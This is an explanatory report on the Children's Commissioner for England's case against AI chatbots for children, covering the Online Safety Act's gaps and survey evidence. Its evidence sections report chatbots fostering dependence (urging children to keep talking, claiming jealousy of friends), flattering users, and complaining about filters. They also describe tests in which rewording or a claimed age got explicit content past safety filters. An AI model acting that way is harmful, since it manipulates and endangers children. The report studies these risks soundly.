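# The Children's Commissioner for England on AI chatbots and companion apps

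## Who is the Children's Commissioner, and which AI chatbots did the Online Safety Act already cover?

The Children's Commissioner for England is a public office that promotes and protects children's rights. Dame Rachel de Souza has held it since 2021. She argues that AI chatbots and companion apps reached children before anyone had shown them to be safe, and that the law should keep them from under-18s until their makers prove they are safe. Her main text on the subject is her May 2026 response to the UK government consultation "Growing up in the online world".

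The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risks to their users, with extra duties towards children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The Act covers some chatbots but not others, depending mostly on technical features such as web search and sharing.

### The office and its powers

The Children Act 2004 created the office, and amendments in force since April 2014 define its main job as "promoting and protecting the rights of children in England", which includes making children's views and interests known. The Commissioner may advise ministers, examine how government proposals would affect children, investigate almost any matter that concerns their rights, bring it before either House of Parliament and publish a report. In this work, she must take reasonable steps to involve children and may not investigate an individual child's case.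 She can hold a separate inquiry if a case raises public policy issues that matter to other children.

Two of her powers let her compel bodies with public functions to act. If one of her reports makes recommendations to such a body, she can require it to state in writing what it will do about them. She can also require such a body to supply any information she reasonably requests, provided the body could lawfully have disclosed it to her anyway. The Children's Commissioner for England's *Data protection impact assessment for use of DfE administrative records* explains that her office collects several datasets from the Department for Education to study children's lives and outcomes.

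Neither power extends to private companies, so the maker of a companion app does not have to reply to her or give her documents. De Souza, who was a head teacher for 20 years before she took the post, has still called technology companies in for questioning. In September 2026 she told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that they had given her "mealy-mouthed words".

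She also told the committee about a dispute with Ofcom over the risk assessments that companies write under the Act. She said Ofcom refused her request to see them and told her it would try to stop her if she used her statutory power to get them, which she was planning to do. Ofcom is a public body, so the dispute will probably depend on whether it could lawfully disclose the documents. Some of their contents may become public anyway, because Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) set an expectation that registered services in Categories 1 and 2A would publish summaries of their children's risk assessments by November 2026.

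Section 41 of the Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consult the Commissioner when it drafts a code of practice or makes more than minor amendments to one. A company that takes the measures recommended in a code counts as having complied with the relevant duty. But the Commissioner is one of many consultees, including ministers, the Information Commissioner and industry representatives, and the draft then goes to the Secretary of State and to Parliament. Despite her role in the consultation, de Souza criticised the children's code, telling the Lords that it felt like "a technical document written for the companies".

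None of this lets her make rules, fine companies or take an app off the market. She has about 30 staff and works by gathering evidence, publishing it and pressing the people who have those powers.

### Chatbots and companions

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation by generating text, speech or images. Most chatbots today use a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on vast quantities of it. The provider can steer the model with hidden settings and standing instructions, as the law lecturer Cody Rei-Anderson (2026) explains in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*. ChatGPT is a general chatbot that people use for study, work, entertainment or conversation.

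An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker designs or markets as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. On Replika, for example, the user talks to an artificial character, which may play a girlfriend. Many characters on Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to, also fit the description.

General chatbots and companion apps differ in design and marketing, but people can use a general chatbot for companionship too. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that eight in ten children and two thirds of adults use chatbots, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. The Online Safety Act applies to a service according to its functions, not whether it is a general chatbot or a companion app.

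### How the Act sorts chatbots

Ofcom has explained the rules several times, most plainly in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search several websites or databases to produce its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. If it fails any one of these conditions, at least some of the Act applies.

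**Sharing between users.** Under section 3 of the Online Safety Act 2023, a user-to-user service is an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A service qualifies if it has a sharing function, even if nobody uses that function and however small a part of the service it is. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) applied this definition to chatbots. A service is user-to-user if it has group chats in which several people talk to the same bot, or a library of bots that users have built for one another. Ofcom wrote the letter after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and after users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

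A search service is or includes a search engine that covers more than one website or database. Ofcom's example in the letter is a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. A chatbot that answers only from what its model learned in training does not meet the definition.

Part 5 of the Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services that publish or display their own pornographic content. This includes material that an automated tool generates in response to a prompt, even if only the person who typed the prompt sees it. Part 5 exempts content that consists only of text, or of text with emojis. A companion app must therefore check users' ages under Part 5 if it sends explicit pictures, but not if it sends only explicit text, even to a child.

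The Act can cover a service based anywhere in the world if it has a significant number of UK users or if the UK is a target market for it.

### What the Act requires where children are likely users

A user-to-user or search service must work out whether children are likely to use it. According to Ofcom's *Quick guide to children's access assessments*, a service without "highly effective" age assurance must assess whether it has a significant number of child users, or is of a kind likely to attract them. Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age.

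If children are likely users, the provider must carry out a children's risk assessment, keep it up to date, and do a new one before any significant change to the service. It must put proportionate safety measures in place, keep written records, and give people an easy way to report harmful content and complain. Ofcom groups the content in question by seriousness:

- Primary priority content is pornography, along with anything that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. User-to-user services must prevent children of any age from encountering it. Search services must minimise the risk that they do.
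- Priority content includes abuse, hatred, bullying, violence, dangerous stunts and harmful substances. Services must protect the age groups at risk from it.
- Non-designated content is anything else that carries a real risk of serious harm to more than a negligible number of UK children. Ofcom has identified depression content and body stigma content as examples.

The Act and Ofcom name kinds of content, and none of these describes a child coming to rely on a chatbot for company over months of individually innocuous messages. Rei-Anderson makes the related point that a chatbot's effects may be harmful even when nothing it generates is illegal or harmful in itself.

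A service that comes under the Act only because it publishes pornography has far fewer duties. It must use highly effective age checks so that children cannot normally encounter the material, keep a record of how it does so and publish a summary. Ofcom can fine a company that breaches the Act up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Three cases

Some social networks include a chatbot, such as the one Meta offers in Messenger. These networks are user-to-user services under the Act, and if a user posts something the chatbot wrote, the network must treat the post as if a person had written it. It is less clear whether the Act covers the chatbot's direct replies to a child. Under Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*, a bot can count as a user only if the provider does not control it. The law firm Winston Taylor, in *Chatbots And The UK's Online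 Safety Act* (2026), reasons that what a network's own bot produces is therefore not user-generated content, and questions whether the safety duties apply to it.

The Act's coverage of user-built bots is also disputed. In its 2024 letter, Ofcom classed anything such a bot creates as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubts this because the definition requires that another user may encounter the content, and other users don't see a private conversation with a bot. In a note to its statement of 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) placed one-to-one chatbot exchanges outside the Act's main safety duties if they involve no search or sharing. Ofcom did not explain in the note how this fits with its 2024 letter.

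The Act seems to apply more clearly to chatbots that search the web, as ChatGPT now can. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in November 2025, said that the Act regulates chatbots that search live websites (*Internet: Safety*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). But the duties cover only what users encounter in or via search results. If a child asks about dieting and gets an answer drawn from live websites, the Act probably protects them. If the child then asks the chatbot for comfort and it replies from its model alone, the main safety duties don't cover that reply.

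Even the dieting answer may not qualify. Search results must respond to a search request "made by the user", and Rei-Anderson thinks it is unclear whether a search that the chatbot runs on the user's behalf meets that test. Winston Taylor reads the definition more broadly, to cover more than copies of other people's pages, but says a chatbot company that relies on someone else's search engine may not control it enough to count as a search provider.

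One-to-one companion apps with no social features are the most likely to fall outside the Online Safety Act. On Replika, no other user can encounter what a person and their character say to each other, and Winston Taylor compares it to a game in which players never meet. If such an app neither searches the web nor generates pornographic images, video or audio, its maker has no duty under the Act to assess the risks to children or to check anyone's age. A small design change can bring an app under the Act. Girlfriend GPT, for example, lets its users share characters, which seems to make it a user-to-user service.

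The pornography rules apply to some AI companion services. On 15 January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into age checks on joi.com, an AI character companion service provided by Novi Ltd (Ofcom, *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance*, 2026).

### The Grok decision

Grok, a chatbot from xAI, is available both as an account on the social network X and as a standalone service. In early 2026, what Ofcom could do depended on which of the two was involved. People had been using the Grok account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

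On 3 February Ofcom announced that this investigation would continue, but that it was not investigating xAI "at this time". On X, other users could see the images, so the duties on illegal content applied. In the standalone service, Grok made an image for one person without searching the internet, so the Act did not let Ofcom investigate the creation of illegal images there. Ofcom could consider only whether xAI had adequate age checks on pornographic material, and it was still considering that. Age checks keep children from seeing such images but don't protect children who appear in them.

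The images were still illegal in the meantime. Possessing an intimate image of a child is a crime whether or not AI generated it. The Information Commissioner's Office also opened an investigation into X and xAI on the same day, over their use of personal data. The gap was in Ofcom's power over the company that supplied the tool.

Ministers described this as a loophole, and the Crime and Policing Act of 2026 has since given them power to extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content. Rei-Anderson thinks "loophole" understates the problem. The Online Safety Act is meant to limit the spread of harmful material, and its risk assessment duties refer to how easily, quickly and widely content may spread. A chatbot can do harm in a conversation that never spreads, so adding chatbot providers to the regulated services might achieve little by itself. That seems right for companion apps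 in particular, where the worry is often the conversation itself.

Coverage by the Act has not brought quick results for children either. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, records that in certain circumstances users who had not proved they were adults could still access pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to illegal content, making no findings on X's duties to children. The investigation was still open nine months after it began.

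## What does the Commissioner say AI chatbots do to children?

De Souza's case against chatbots now centres on children's private conversations with them, which the Online Safety Act mostly does not cover. In early 2024 she worried mainly about what people could do to children with AI, such as making sexual images of them. By May 2026 she wanted no child to go to a chatbot for comfort.

### The 2024 blog post

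She set out her early view in a blog post, *The Children's Commissioner's view on artificial intelligence (AI)*. The news archive of the Children's Commissioner for England (2024) dates it to 2 February 2024, about three months after the Act became law. She wanted to "sound a note of caution", partly because the government's white paper on AI said very little about children, and she listed six risks:

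- bullying and sexual harassment with AI-generated text or images
- AI-generated child sexual abuse material, including images made from pictures of real children
- disinformation and fraud
- damage to formal assessments and to children's learning
- loss of privacy, since AI tools rely on large datasets
- bias in a system's design or data that leads to discrimination

De Souza did not mention companionship. She knew that children were talking to chatbots, because she cited Ofcom research that found My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, was the generative AI tool they used most. But concern about AI had "not been a major theme" in her work with children. Those who raised it mostly feared for their future jobs, like the 11-year-old girl who expected robots to replace farmers. De Souza asked for more work on how children could use the technology safely, and did not propose an age limit.

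She also wrote that "AI is not covered by the Act", which was too sweeping. Ofcom has confirmed that the Act makes no exception for AI-generated posts, so it did cover the bullying and abuse imagery on her list once somebody shared it on a social network, though not an abuser's offline use of AI tools, which she also mentioned. Earlier in the same post, she had more accurately described AI as a technology "not fully covered by the existing regulatory regime".

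In fairness to the Commissioner, the legal position was hard to see in February 2024. The Online Safety Act's safety duties were not yet protecting children on any service, with or without AI. Ofcom's open letter on chatbots came nine months later, on 8 November 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2024). Even then, Lindsey Fussell, the Ofcom director who signed the letter, described the duties as "not yet live". The Commissioner's sentence is closest to true for one-to-one companion apps, which she did not mention.

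### How her position hardened

By April 2025, the Commissioner presented chatbots as rivals to adults. *Warning kids are turning to tech for answers* (Fox and White, 2025), published before she spoke, reported that she planned to tell a London conference that adults must prove they will "respond more quickly" to children than ChatGPT does. The speech was a warning to adults about a gap they had left, and she made no demand of the companies in the passage on ChatGPT.

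Later that month, in the press notice *Children's Commissioner calls for immediate ban of AI apps* (2025), she did ask the government to ban apps that generate sexually explicit deepfakes of children. She saw no positive reason for such apps to exist. That argument does not apply to general chatbots, which she accepts have some good uses.

In February 2026 the Prime Minister announced plans to bring more chatbots under the Act. De Souza welcomed the plans in her *Statement from the Children's Commissioner on plans to tighten online safety laws*. She counted the use of AI chatbots among the "legal loopholes that leave children at risk".

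Her response to the consultation, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), followed three months later. She wrote that she had "resisted calls for bans until now" and that online services with harmful features should have no access to under-18s until they could prove they were safe. She wanted the same rule for AI chatbots because she feared that the country was repeating its mistake with social media. She was "truly alarmed" by the use of chatbots for emotional companionship, although she described what she had heard from children as "limited anecdotal evidence".

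### Why she would not discuss the benefits

The UK Government's consultation paper, *Growing up in the online world*, asked what benefits chatbots bring to children and suggested search, education and creativity as examples. De Souza agreed that there were some benefits, but said she could not "engage in a discussion" about them while chatbots had no standard safety testing and were largely outside regulation. She rejects weighing benefits against risks altogether. In her view, any new technology must be proven safe and shown to promote children's wellbeing.

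This is a precautionary argument. It depends on nobody yet knowing enough to call chatbots safe, and doesn't require evidence that they harm many children. The Commissioner points to unknowns such as the quality of the data on which companies train their models. In the same answer, though, she makes the much stronger claim that chatbots have already proved unsafe for children and adults. That claim needs cases of actual harm to support it, and she gives none there.

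If chatbots help some children to learn, those children lose out while everyone waits for the proof, and the Commissioner does not count that loss. She could still be right that the wait is worth it, but to show that, she would have to do some of the weighing she has ruled out.

### Emotional support

The Commissioner says children should not turn to AI for emotional support "under any circumstances". She says trusted adults, families and schools should meet their emotional needs, with trained professionals where necessary. She argues that if adults come to treat AI as a normal source of comfort, it may crowd out irreplaceable human relationships at the age when those relationships do most to shape a child.

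The first part of the argument is that a child who gets comfort from a chatbot may look for less of it from people. The second is that a 12-year-old may still be learning how to confide in a friend or make up after a quarrel, whereas an adult who spends a lonely year talking to a chatbot has already learned. Both parts are plausible, but de Souza describes the first as a risk, not as something she has measured.

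The hard case is a child who has nobody to talk to. The government's paper reports that some children give this as their reason for using chatbots, and for them there may be no relationship for a chatbot to displace. De Souza would presumably answer that adults should provide one, but that can be a long way off. In her office's survey of schools and colleges, as Fox and White reported, 71% named access to children's mental health services as a major concern. A rule against AI comfort would not by itself shorten a waiting list, but a cheap substitute might weaken the pressure to shorten it, which may be part of what she means by "normalising" AI as an emotional resource.

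"Under any circumstances" does not fit easily with the rest of her response. Her general rule allows a chatbot to have access to children once its maker has proved it safe, but her rule on emotional support has no such condition. If a company did prove that its chatbot was safe and good for children's wellbeing, the general rule would seem to allow a 15-year-old to tell it about a bad day, but the rule on emotional support would not. She does not say which rule would prevail.

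### Vulnerability, safeguarding and consent

De Souza adds three arguments that apply to all chatbots. The first is that they can fit what they generate to a child's "expressed interests and vulnerabilities". Unlike a social media feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot writes a new reply based on what the child has just typed and, if it has a memory, on what the child typed last month. If a girl tells it that she hates her body, it can use that in all its later replies. But the same ability is useful in a tutor, and the government's paper lists personalised learning among AI's benefits. So the danger depends on what the company has trained the chatbot to do with a child's vulnerabilities.

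She also argues that chatbots lack any "genuine safeguarding instinct". In British schools and social services, safeguarding means noticing that a child may be at risk and getting help. A teacher who hears a pupil hint at trouble at home can watch the child's face, ask a careful question and tell a colleague whose job is to act on it. A chatbot has only the messages, and it can alert someone only if its maker has built a way to do so.

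De Souza blames this on an architecture "oriented toward engagement and response". She is right about response, since chatbots are built to answer whatever they receive. But keeping people talking is a result of how a company trains and designs its product, and companies can choose differently. The Department for Education already expects them to do so in schools. According to the UK Government, the department's product standards for classroom AI rule out manipulative or persuasive design and language that simulates emotion, and require mental health and safeguarding protocols. De Souza's word "genuine" suggests that she would not accept such protocols as a full replacement for a person's judgement, though they might be enough for an AI maths tutor.

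The Commissioner's third argument is that a child cannot give meaningful informed consent to an interaction whose output even the developers cannot predict. To consent to something, you have to know roughly what it is, and nobody can tell the child that in advance. This seems the weakest of her arguments because it also applies to adults, who can't predict the output either. Developers can also test a chatbot thousands of times and measure how often it produces something harmful, even though they cannot foresee any single reply. The argument therefore supports testing before release, which she also wants, better than it supports a rule for children alone.

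### Sexual content, bad advice and the government's list

Sexual role-play and false answers are prominent public concerns about chatbots, but they appear in de Souza's response mainly through a list that the government wrote. Question 27 of the consultation asked which chatbot features are "most risky for children" and offered twelve features, plus "other", "none" and "don't know".

Several of the twelve concern how closely a chatbot resembles a person, through realistic interaction and the imitation of friendship, romance and empathy. Personalisation, flattery, questions that invite another message, memory across sessions and letting children have accounts may draw a child back or keep the conversation going. The rest concern the chatbot's output, namely the type of content (video, text, audio or image), false or misleading answers, and sexual or other mature content, including romantic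 role-play.

De Souza replied that all the features are risky. She did not rank them or discuss them individually, so her answer gives a regulator little help in deciding what to tackle first. Some probably matter far more than others. Sexual role-play could clearly harm a 13-year-old, while an account is less obviously dangerous in itself and may be what lets a company apply a child's settings.

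When the Commissioner discusses sexual material in her own words, she writes about deepfakes. She cites her research on sexually explicit deepfakes, in which children who had never been victims said they had changed their behaviour to protect themselves. Elsewhere in the response she names AI's capacity to create intimate images of people without their consent as a new category of risk. This evidence is of little use for understanding sexual role-play with chatbots, because a deepfake is made by someone using a tool against a child, while in role-play the child is the user and the chatbot is the other party.

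Bad advice gets even less space. The list includes it as "hallucination", the usual term for a confident answer that a model has made up. In her foreword, de Souza objects that adults are "far too relaxed" about children who go to chatbots for advice and guidance, and says a child in distress needs a trusted professional. Her answers on chatbots give no example of a child who followed dangerous advice from one.

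### What she told the Lords

De Souza sounded milder when she gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 1 September 2026. The transcript is uncorrected, meaning neither she nor the members had yet had a chance to fix errors in it.

The Commissioner said children "see the double-sided nature" of AI. They are excited by it and expect it to change their lives. "They are all using it," she said, including to mark their homework. Ofcom later put the figure at eight in ten. Some children complained that they had applied for job after job and received only automated replies, and some told her about friends "who think the AI is their friend". When her office polled 14- to 19-year-olds about their biggest concerns, AI ranked very low.

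Most of this is compatible with what she wrote in May about what adults should allow, because in September she was largely reporting what children think. She told the same committee that adults must listen to children but need not do everything they ask. She was not mild throughout that day, and also spoke of children "dealing with horrors around AI", giving apps that create fake nudes as her example. She had repeated in June, in her *Statement from the Children's Commissioner on the social media ban*, that services with harmful features should be kept from under-18s until proven safe, though she did not mention chatbots.

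The Commissioner's evidence suggests that her position hardened because her own judgement of the danger changed, not because of children's worries. AI was a minor concern for children in her 2024 post and again in the 2026 poll, with fake nudes the main exception. But children may be poor judges of a harm that feels like friendship.

The Commissioner's May and September statements differ on schoolwork. Her May rule applies to "any and every AI chatbot", so read literally, it would stop a 16-year-old from using ChatGPT to revise for exams until OpenAI, its maker, had proved it safe. In September she described AI in classrooms as a fact and did not object to it. When a peer asked her directly whether she would allow ChatGPT in schools, she didn't give her own view and said she would come back in February 2027 with the answers of a million children.

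## How good is the evidence for these risks?

Surveys show that many children use chatbots for advice, some use them for comfort, and a minority have received sexual material or harmful suggestions from them. There is much less evidence about how any of this affects children. De Souza has published very little research of her own on chatbots, so most of it comes from other organisations. Her lack of published research matters most for her claim that chatbots have already proved unsafe.

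### The Commissioner's own evidence

In her May 2026 response, the Children's Commissioner for England acknowledges that she has little evidence. She cites "limited anecdotal evidence" from children and mentions a "developing evidence base" on children who use language models for companionship, but she names no outside study in her answers on chatbots.

The polling company OnePoll surveyed 2,000 UK children aged 6 to 17 for the Children's Commissioner's office between 10 and 17 April 2026. Among those aged 13 to 17, 15% had seen content promoting eating disorders in the previous three months, and 13% had seen content promoting suicide or self-harm. Of the teenagers who played video games, 51% had received a message from a stranger while playing. Her response includes these findings but no figures on chatbots from the same survey.

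In May, the Children's Commissioner's press notice *New polling shows teenagers uncertain about voting* reported that 8% of 13- to 17-year-olds worried about AI, compared with 43% who worried about getting a good job and 28% about war and conflict. She was probably referring to this poll when she told the Lords that AI ranked very low, although she gave the age range there as 14 to 19.

The Commissioner's most substantial research on AI is her 2025 report on nudification tools, the apps that make fake nudes. It supports her case on chatbots only by analogy. The report is good evidence that a harmful AI product can reach the public before anyone has tested its effects on children, and the same may be true of chatbots. But it doesn't measure how many children confide in a chatbot or whether those children then see less of their friends. The analogy is also limited because a nudification app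 does harm when it works as its maker intended, while a chatbot can work as intended without doing harm, for example when it explains fractions.

The children at risk from deepfakes also differ from those at risk from chatbots. In her foreword to the report, the Children's Commissioner writes that 99% of sexually explicit deepfakes online are of women and girls. By contrast, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) found in *Talking to machines* that Australian boys and girls were equally likely to use chatbots and used them in similar ways.

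The Children's Commissioner's office does not seem to have published a study of chatbots since May. The reports its *Our work* page lists for July and August 2026 are about disabled children's access to play and about support for students who have been in care.

More evidence should come in February 2027, when the Children's Commissioner is due to publish the results of the Big Future, her third and last large survey of children. She told the Communications and Digital Committee on 1 September that the survey included questions about AI and had received 625,000 responses. It closed on 23 October, and her web page *The Big Future* now gives the total as over a million children.

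The Children's Commissioner's Big Future Survey will not settle whether chatbots harm children, even with a million responses. Her *The Big Future Survey, 2026 Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a voluntary online survey that reaches children mainly through their schools. Anyone can answer it and skip any question. If the schools that took part differ from those that didn't, more responses won't correct for that. The survey collects no names, so her office cannot go back to the same children a year later to see how they have changed. The Children's Commissioner's *The Big Future stakeholder toolkit* (2026) allows five to ten minutes for the survey, which covers school, voting, local areas and online safety, so there is little room for detail on chatbots.

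The survey's size will still be useful. The Commissioner's office sent it to places including young offender institutions and mental health units, and a sample of 1,000 would include hardly any children from these.

### Who the outside surveys asked

Internet Matters, a British organisation that advises families on online safety, published the first large UK study, *Me, myself and AI* (2025). In April and May 2025, it surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 64% had used a chatbot. The researchers also held focus groups with 27 teenagers who used chatbots regularly, and spent 17 days testing ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI while posing as a 12-year-old boy and a 15-year-old girl.

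Herbert and colleagues at Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 from 2 February to 4 March 2026. They found that 78% had used an AI assistant, meaning a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and 8% had used an AI companion. The children came from a commercial panel that recruits through parents. The researchers matched the sample to the population on age, sex, region and other characteristics, but families who join survey panels may differ from other families in ways nobody measured. Some children may also have hidden their use of companion apps. Only 43% of parents whose child had used one knew about it.

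The newest UK figures are from Ofcom's research of 24 November 2026. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, and that 35% of those users did so daily. More than half used them for homework or hobbies. On the same day, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on how people in the UK engage with AI companions and what that could mean for online safety. Both came six months after de Souza's response.

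The Internet Matters and Australian surveys each relied on children's own accounts, collected once. This is a reasonable way to find out how many children use a chatbot for comfort or remember a bad experience with one. But it can't show whether the chatbot made a child lonelier or a lonely child went looking for a chatbot.

### Sexual content

Some teenagers use chatbots for romance on purpose. In the Australian survey, 7% of users aged 13 to 17 had flirted with a chatbot, been romantic with one or treated one as someone to date. The figure was 21% among users who described themselves as gay, bisexual or otherwise not straight, but the survey had only 86 such users.

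The survey also measured exposure. Again, 7% of teenage users, about 70 teenagers, said a chatbot had sent them a nude or sexual image or exchanged messages with them about kissing or sex. Herbert and colleagues did not ask whether the teenagers had requested this, and they point out that exploring sexuality is a normal part of growing up. The 7% would include both a 17-year-old who asked about kissing and a 13-year-old who received pornography unprompted, so it is not a rate of harm.

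The tests by Internet Matters don't depend on anyone's memory. Snapchat's My AI gave a test profile of a 15-year-old girl an explicit description of a sexual position. When the researchers tried the same prompt another day, it declined at first, then listed several positions after they reworded the request. ChatGPT refused to give detailed instructions on sex until the user said she had just turned 16. These results show that the filters could fail, but not how often they fail for real children, because adults wrote the prompts and used only two profiles. The products also change quickly, and ChatGPT had at least seven updates during the research.

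Evidence about companion apps comes from the companies themselves. In October 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected users. The regulator's *eSafety report shows AI companions are putting children at risk* summarises their answers. None of the four had robust age checks, relying instead on app store ratings or on users stating their own age. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. The answers are fairly convincing because companies have little reason to invent such failings when replying to a regulator.

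The review's findings are also partly out of date. Character.AI has since brought in age checks for Australian users and removed open chat for under-18s, and Chub AI has withdrawn from Australia. The review shows that safeguards were missing, which makes exposure more likely, but it did not study any children.

To show harm, researchers would need to identify which teenagers had sought sexual conversations, then compare their later distress, or their later expectations of a partner, with those of similar teenagers who had no such conversations.

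### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that may displace relationships with people. Many children talk to chatbots about their feelings, but far fewer say they want a friend. In Australia, 22% of users had chatted about feelings or challenges, while about 5% said they had wanted a friend. In the UK, about 6% of users in the Internet Matters survey wanted a friend, and Ofcom found that 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot for company or someone to talk to. The three surveys asked different questions, but in each one fewer than 10% of users were looking for company.

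Internet Matters found a much higher figure, with 35% of child users agreeing that talking to a chatbot is like talking to a friend. That describes how the conversation feels, and a child can agree with it without depending on the chatbot. Two other answers come closer to dependence: 12% said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to speak to, and 15% said they would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person.

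These answers were more common among children whom Internet Matters classed as vulnerable, meaning those who receive special educational needs support or have a health condition that requires professional help. Of these, 16% had used a chatbot because they wanted a friend, compared with 4% of other children. The 16% is about 21 of 133 children, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10% to 22%, but even 10% is well above 4%.

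It is harder to say whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Herbert and colleagues cite a 2026 US study by O'Neil and colleagues of children aged 9 to 17, which found that users who were lonely or had trouble making friends were especially likely to confide in AI. This could be because chatbots made children lonely, because lonely children turned to chatbots, or both.

The Australian survey did ask about chatbot behaviour that could encourage dependence. It found that 13% of users had experienced what the researchers call controlling behaviour:

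- 8% said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop.
- 5% said it had suggested that it was the only one who really understood them.
- 4% said it had suggested that they wouldn't be okay without it.
- 3% said it had claimed to be jealous of time they spent with friends or family.

This is probably the best evidence so far for de Souza's fear that chatbots will crowd out human relationships, because the last three kinds of message work directly against those relationships. The 8% figure is more doubtful, because many chatbots end an answer with a question and some children may have counted that as an attempt to keep them talking.

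Other answers in the same survey suggest that most children still confide in people. Among users who had felt something negative because of a chatbot, 63% had told a real person about it at least some of the time, and 46% had told the chatbot. Teenagers were less likely than younger children to tell a person (59% compared with 73%).

The survey also supports the Commissioner's decision to include general chatbots in her rule. Half of the children who had used an assistant, or about 39% of all the children surveyed, had used it for something personal or social, such as health advice or a chat about their interests. Only about 4% of all the children had used a companion app in these ways, because few had used one at all. Companion users were more likely to role-play, flirt or just hang out, but roughly the same share of each group had talked about their feelings.

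A study of dependence would have to follow the same children for a year or more, and measure their loneliness and the time they spent with friends before and after they began confiding in a chatbot.

### Bad advice

Advice is the most common of these three uses. Internet Matters found that 23% of child users in the UK had asked a chatbot for advice. In Australia, 33% of users had asked what to do in a situation, 33% had asked about their physical health and 20% about their mental health. The share who had asked about their mental health was 39% among children with a diagnosed mental health condition.

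Many children who use chatbots trust the answers. In the UK survey, 40% of users had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, and another 36% were unsure whether they should be concerned. Some of that trust may be sensible, since a child who asks how to revise for a test will usually get a decent answer.

The Australian researchers asked users about plainly harmful advice, and 6% said they had received some. Four per cent said a chatbot had suggested it was okay to do something that might upset or hurt another person, and 4% said the same about something that might hurt themselves. These figures may be too low, because a child who doesn't recognise advice as bad, such as a girl who trusts a dangerous diet plan, probably wouldn't report it.

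The Internet Matters researchers, posing as the 15-year-old, asked the three chatbots about weight loss and restrictive eating. ChatGPT directed her to Childline, a British helpline for children. My AI refused to give specifics and told her to look for reputable sources, without naming any. A Character.AI chatbot began to give advice on rapid weight loss before a filter cut it off, and then complained about the filter. The eSafety Commissioner's review similarly found that three of its four companion apps, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, did not direct users to crisis support when they detected talk of self-harm.

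None of this shows what children did next. To find out, researchers would need chat logs alongside records of what happened to the child, the kind of evidence that comes out in court. Internet Matters describes a lawsuit that a mother in Florida filed in 2024, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had abusive and sexual exchanges with her teenage son and encouraged him to take his own life. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for legislators in the US state of Virginia, says that journalists and academics have begun to find harms, especially from long-term use. It also reports that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. Individual cases can show that terrible outcomes are possible, but not how common they are among so many users.

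A fair test would also consider where else the child would have gone for advice. Friends and web forums give bad advice too. A mediocre chatbot answer is a loss if the child would otherwise have asked a school nurse, but it may be an improvement if they would have gone to a forum that promotes starvation.

### Studies of effects, and of benefits

Research that follows children over time, or assigns some to use a chatbot differently from others, could answer questions that these surveys can't. In July 2025, Internet Matters described the evidence on long-term effects, good or bad, as limited. Herbert and colleagues call their study exploratory and say it does not cover all potential harms or benefits.

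Some of the research cited in this debate is about adults. Internet Matters mentions an MIT Media Lab experiment in which adults wrote essays and those using ChatGPT had the lowest brain engagement. The UK government's research overview *Beyond the headlines* cites two 2025 works on AI companions: a review of romantic companions by Ho and colleagues, and a study by Guingrich and Graziano of how people perceive chatbots, including their benefits for social health. Neither is a study of how children develop. De Souza argues that children are still learning how to form relationships, so adults' experience may be a poor guide to the effects on them.

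The evidence for benefits has much the same weakness as the evidence for harm, because most of it relies on children's own accounts. In the UK survey, 69% of users aged 13 to 17 said they had learned something new from a chatbot. One 17-year-old girl in a focus group practised Spanish with a chatbot because nobody at home spoke the language, and a boy of the same age got breathing exercises for exam stress. In Australia, 85% of users said a chatbot had made them feel something positive at least some of the time, and 47% said the same about negative feelings.

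Some of the good feelings users reported are ambiguous. In the Australian survey, 62% of users had felt "reassured or proved right". A chatbot that agrees with whatever a child types would produce that feeling whether or not the child was right. Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy, and Internet Matters warns that it can reinforce harmful thoughts.

Children with disabilities, including those with mental health conditions, were more likely than other children to say a chatbot had made them feel liked, valued or accepted (51% against 44%), but also more likely to say it had made them feel something negative (54% against 45%). So an age limit that protects these children might also take away something that makes some of them feel accepted. We can't tell from a survey which effect is larger.

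An experiment could help, but giving companion apps to lonely 12-year-olds would be hard to justify. A more acceptable design would start with teenagers who already use a chatbot. With their consent and their parents', researchers could switch off the chatbot's memory or its follow-up questions for a random half of them, then compare the two groups' loneliness and time with friends some months later. The companies are best placed to make this possible because they control the features and hold the records, which is a practical argument for de Souza's view that the burden of proof should fall on them.

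## What does the Commissioner want the law to do, and how far has the government gone?

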